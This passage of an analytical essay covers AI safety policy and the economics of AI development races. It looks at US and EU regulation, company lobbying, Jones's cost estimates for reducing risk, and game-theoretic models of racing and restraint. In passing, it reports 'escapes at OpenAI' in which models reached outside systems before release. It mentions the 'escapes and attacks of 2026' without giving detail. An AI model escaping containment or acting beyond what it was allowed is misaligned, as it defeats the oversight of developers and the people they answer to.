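In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful" and argues that onerous regulation hinders American leadership in AI.

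The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so states have passed their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

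The California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as Biden's order. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were among the most capable in the world. A limit on computing power can therefore become outdated as companies learn to train better models with less of it.

Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, saying that companies faced inconsistent and costly rules. The White House has also proposed that Congress override such laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not passed the plan by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. An earlier proposal to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

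The EU has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, although France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, had successfully lobbied to weaken those rules. Chatham House says the EU has since moved away from safety towards competitiveness, under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. The British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment.

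### The money at stake

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in total on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of it is for AI. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. At the rate they planned, the four companies would spend that amount in well under a day.

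Investors expect this spending to pay off. Basu reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its public share sale, described how it could reach a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company that has promised investors rapid growth has a strong reason to avoid a long delay, even if its leaders want one.

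A slowdown might also help whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. An agreement that kept every company in its present position would suit Anthropic better than it would suit a competitor trying to catch up.

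Companies have also tried to influence the law:

- **California.** OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic cautiously favoured it after the sponsors weakened it, and endorsed the milder law of 2025.
- **Brussels.** The digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU rose by more than half in the four years to 2025 and reached $175 million a year, according to Chatham House. This covers all digital policy, not only AI.
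- **The American midterm elections of 2026.** Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

Brockman helped pay for a campaign against state regulation before he proposed limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since he could want one national or international rule instead of fifty state rules. But a company that opposes the rules being proposed while calling for better ones can delay regulation for a long time.

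### Opposition on the merits

Many people oppose limits for reasons other than their own profits. Slower progress would delay benefits that even supporters of limits expect to be enormous. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a one-year slowdown delayed a cure by a year, up to 10 million more people could die.

That is about 0.12 percent of the people alive today. Counting only their lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent would accept the delay if the extra year removed a fortieth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would reject the delay even if the year removed all of it. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore leads even people who care equally about saving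 lives to opposite conclusions.

Others worry that limits would concentrate power. If only a few approved companies could build the strongest AI, they and the governments supervising them would have great influence over everyone else. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman has also warned against a few organisations controlling AI, though he supports independent audits and shared standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent such a concentration.

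In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) share this worry but are also doubtful about the risk. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. That would leave time to fix problems as they appear. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, and would rather strengthen defences such as computer security.

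AI has advanced quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof makes it harder to doubt what AI will be able to do, but doesn't show how fast hospitals or governments will adopt it. The escapes at OpenAI challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view more directly, because those models reached outside systems before anyone had chosen to release them.

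## How far the collective-action model fits AI risk

Altman and Brockman complain that cautious AI companies fall behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when they were at OpenAI. Testing an AI system takes time and money that a company could spend on finishing it sooner. If being first is valuable, a company that tests less moves ahead, and its competitors then have a reason to test less too. The companies end up in much the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues compare this with pollution, where competition between companies also harms the public.

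Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. AI companies face weaker pressure, since customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never use it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more than its assets are worth.

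In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik applies the argument to countries. He calls climate change a particularly close parallel, because the dangers of AI also cross borders and one country could regulate AI while others kept developing it. He concludes that only enforceable rules will work. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious. They point out that developers' interests conflict in some situations, such as a race, but coincide in others, such as agreeing on a common technical platform.

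AI risk differs from climate change in how free riding affects the free rider. A country that free rides on other countries' emission cuts still gets almost all the benefit of those cuts. A developer that races towards dangerous AI endangers itself along with everyone else, and may undo all the safety that others have achieved. Avoiding an AI disaster is therefore closer to eradicating a disease, where the result depends on the weakest effort. Inventing a safety method depends on the best effort, since one laboratory can publish it for everybody. Developers may leave others to pay for the research, but they still have a selfish reason to use the results.

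### What safety would cost

Making AI safer costs money for research and testing, and it may also delay the benefits of AI. These costs could differ enormously.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much research to reduce the risk would be worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

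Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. It also assumes that unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. It gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, it is worth spending 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

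| Assumption | Share of output worth spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Main example** | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| **Initial risk of 0.5%** | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| **Only a fifth of the risk is removable** | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| **A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk** | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| **One future generation counts too** | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of output. It was worth spending at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or the research hardly reduced it. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other assumptions are unchanged.

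Actual spending seems to be far lower, though estimates are poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold. One percent of American output is about $300 billion a year, so a thousandfold shortfall from that level would put spending at $300 million. The post is a weak source because its writer is pseudonymous and used AI to help write it. Any total also depends on what counts as safety research. But even $3 billion, ten times as much, would be only 0.01 percent of American output.

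Jones uses American incomes and an American value of life. If his assumptions are roughly right, the United States would gain by paying for the research alone, as long as the results also reduced the danger from AI built elsewhere. Free riding between countries would then be a poor explanation for low spending. A single company, however, would pay the whole cost of its research and receive only a small part of the benefit.

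These results don't show that AI risk is cheap to solve. In Jones's main example, a decade of enormous spending removes only a third of the risk. Engineers know how to replace a coal plant and roughly what it costs, but nobody knows what it would take to make a superhuman AI safe.

Delay could cost much more than research. If AI were about to raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, delaying it by one year would leave output about 7 percent lower in every later year. Whether delay is worth that loss depends heavily on people's values. In lecture slides, Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for 10 percent growth. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the answer is 33 percent. If each doubling improves life less than the one before, as most of us would probably say, the answer falls to 2 percent or less. But if AI would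 also halve death rates, it rises to about 25 percent, because people would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

### Two developers, and when each would race

Suppose two companies can each hold back or race. A company that races alone gains *g*, here $10 billion, and adds a probability *r* of a disaster that would cost each company *L*, here $1 trillion. If *r* is 2 percent, the expected loss to each is *r* × *L*, or $20 billion. That is twice the gain, so neither company wants to be the first to race. Restraint is stable whenever *r* × *L* is at least *g*.

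Now suppose B is already racing. If A holds back, it falls behind and loses $10 billion, a loss it can avoid by joining. B has already created most of the danger, so A adds only 0.5 percentage points (*s*) to the risk, an expected loss of $5 billion. Racing pays when *s* × *L* is less than the gain from joining. The table gives A's expected result in billions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B races |
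|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −30 |
| **A races** | −10 | −25 |

This is an assurance game. If both companies race, each is $25 billion worse off than if both had held back, but a company that holds back while the other races is $30 billion worse off. A company does best to hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will race is below two in three.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. In this example, trust makes A think B is more likely to hold back. The other four concern the payoffs: a large shared gain if both hold back, a small advantage from racing alone, a small loss from being left behind, and a large shared loss if both race.

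The game the companies are in depends on the size of the risk. If *s* is always a quarter of *r* and *r* is below 1 percent, each company races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did, as in ordinary free riding. When *r* is between 1 and 4 percent, both companies racing and both holding back are stable outcomes. Above 4 percent, each company holds back even if the other races.

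Disagreement about *r* can therefore start a race by itself. Suppose B thinks *r* is 2 percent but A thinks it is 0.5 percent. A expects to lose only $5 billion from the added risk and gain $10 billion, so it races. B would otherwise have held back, but it joins to avoid falling behind, even though it expects the race to leave it $25 billion worse off. Better communication wouldn't help, because A would truthfully say that it intended to race. Evidence might help if it persuaded A that *r* was above 1 percent.

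A single developer who badly underestimates the risk is enough to start the race, so a race becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five developers and 65 percent with ten.

The companies' losses may also be a small part of the total. If a disaster would cost the rest of the world $100 trillion, A's 0.5 percent risk imposes an expected loss of $500 billion on other people. Faster progress might benefit them too, but A has little reason to work out whether the benefit outweighs that loss.

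Some company leaders describe their position as an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men. Neither committed himself to anything by saying this, so it is only modest evidence of what they would do.

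### More competitors, more information

Researchers have built more detailed models of such races. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives each of *n* teams a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

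If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety, if that figure is above 1. A team with more competitors is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

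The table applies their formulas when μ is 2 and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1).

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

Reducing hostility between teams (*e*) to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 percent. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

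The finding that information is dangerous depends partly on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a leader who knows that a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead makes winning much more likely. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and this usually outweighs the danger when they learn they are close.

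The warning about more competitors has better support. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers could therefore make AI safer in some circumstances, but they would also concentrate power, which many opponents of limits already fear.

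In these models, each developer chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop AI until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point at which either would want to stop if its rival already had. If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster can also be stable. But when firms suspect that their rival might never stop, faster news can keep them racing, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

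*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. It finds the same three ranges of risk as in the example of A and B. When the risk is low, firms always race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when it is high, they have reason to slow down.

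Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as AI could, and that there is a constant yearly risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, firms that care only about profit will race if that risk is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and waiting for safety are both stable. These are very high risks to run for profit. If safety advanced at 80 percent of AI's top speed, the thresholds would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because firms would give up less by waiting. So safety research can also make an agreement easier to keep.

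Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In the same example, with safety at half speed and profits discounted at 15 percent a year, a 7 percent yearly risk can sustain restraint even if firms keep new models secret for nearly five years. At a 5.2 percent risk, restraint breaks down if firms can hide new models for more than about five months. Companies do use their best models internally before releasing them, so the evaluators with inside access that Amodei has proposed would help most when firms are barely willing to hold back.

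Economists and philosophers have reached opposite conclusions about races between states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find that a moratorium serves both states' interests if the states consider losing control of AI bad enough compared with losing the race. If the states are less concerned about losing control, they may race, each may be willing to stop only if it trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

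*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a greater shared danger doesn't deter racing at all when the winner takes nearly everything. In the example of A and B, this is like having a very small *s* and a very large gain from joining. If my rival will expose me to the same disaster whatever I do, the size of the disaster gives me no reason to hold back. The disagreement is therefore largely about two things nobody has measured, how much danger a second racer adds and how much the winner gets.

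### Is AI easier or harder than climate change?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, is a harder problem than climate change. Overfishing and climate change become easier to solve as the damage grows, according to the essay, because cooperation becomes visibly worthwhile and there is less to gain from cheating. The advantage of leading in AI doesn't shrink in this way, and may grow. Countries can also respond to one another's emissions for decades, whereas the first to build AGI might win permanently. Outsiders also can't easily see an unsafe model inside a data centre.

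Those differences are real, but the essay makes the race sound more final than it has been so far. Companies release new models every few months and often overtake one another. Askell and colleagues allow for an endless race of this kind, in which no single success decides the race and companies can respond each round to what the others did. They also point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The escapes and attacks of 2026 have also made the damage more visible.

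The essay also admits that a country may gain nothing by winning the race, because it may be unable to control the superintelligence it builds. If both sides came to believe that racing makes loss of control likely, they would be in an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation would deliver most of the benefits with much less risk.

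*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, lists reasons AI risk could be easier or harder to address than climate change. It could be easier because, according to the essay, safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That is plausible for research and testing but, as the growth example shows, not for a long delay. Many people in the AI industry also acknowledge the danger, while for decades few in the fossil fuel industry did. AI risk could be harder to address because it is much harder to measure than warming. Clean energy can also now be cheaper than coal, while safe AI, according to the essay, will probably never be cheaper than unsafe AI.

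The small number of developers is probably the strongest reason to expect an agreement on AI to be easier than one on climate. Nearly every activity in every country produces greenhouse gases, but Roussel and colleagues model only two states, citing the extreme concentration of computing power and talent. A few companies also make most of the advanced chips that the largest models need. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and a handful of companies can notice if one of them cheats.

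This advantage may shrink as companies learn to train good models with less computing power. Governments would then have to keep tightening any limits that depend on controlling chips.

The speed of AI development makes an agreement harder. Climate negotiators have met for more than thirty years, and a year's delay has usually meant a little more warming. Amodei spoke of 6 to 12 months before AI agents could take over the internet. If he is roughly right, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate and two to ratify would come too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would shorten the time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

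Nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous. In the poker-chip experiments, cooperation collapsed when the threshold for disaster could lie anywhere in a wide range, and estimates of dangerous AI capability vary far more than estimates of dangerous warming. Negotiators could still agree on a limit, but a company that thinks the danger starts well above it would have little to fear from going slightly over. The agreement itself would have to penalize companies that exceed the limit.

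### Rivalry abroad and conflict at home

Some researchers think conflict between winners and losers within countries explains climate policy better than free riding between countries does. Their argument may also apply to AI. If it does, we would expect a government to reject even safety rules that would help its own citizens regardless of what other countries did.

Requiring companies to report accidents and submit to outside audits could be such a rule. It would slow development only slightly, and Americans would be among the first to benefit from safer American models. Yet the US still has no general federal law of this kind. Much of the industry has lobbied against stricter rules, while the people who might benefit are numerous and unorganised. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly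 and 2 percent said too slowly, but the issue may decide few people's votes.

Domestic conflict is therefore the better explanation for the lack of basic safety rules, but it explains the lack of limits on AI progress less well. Such limits could help China if China ignored them, so an American government might refuse them even if no company lobbied against them. It is hard to tell how much the fear of China matters, because companies that oppose regulation for other reasons also have a strong incentive to mention China.

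The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for the model. A company that races only because its competitors do should welcome rules that bind them all. Juvshik reports that OpenAI said in April 2023 that powerful AI systems needed regulation, but the company opposed California's safety bill the following year, perhaps because it preferred a national law. Amodei, Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposals fit this pattern better, although none of them has yet had to accept a binding limit.

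Some developers and governments may also believe that the benefits of fast progress outweigh the risks. They would then carry on even if every rival stopped, and neither an agreement with competitors nor a defeat for the lobbyists would change their minds. The disagreement would be about facts and values, as it was for company A when it judged the risk to be 0.5 percent. Nobody can yet tell how many developers would carry on, because their rivals have never all stopped.
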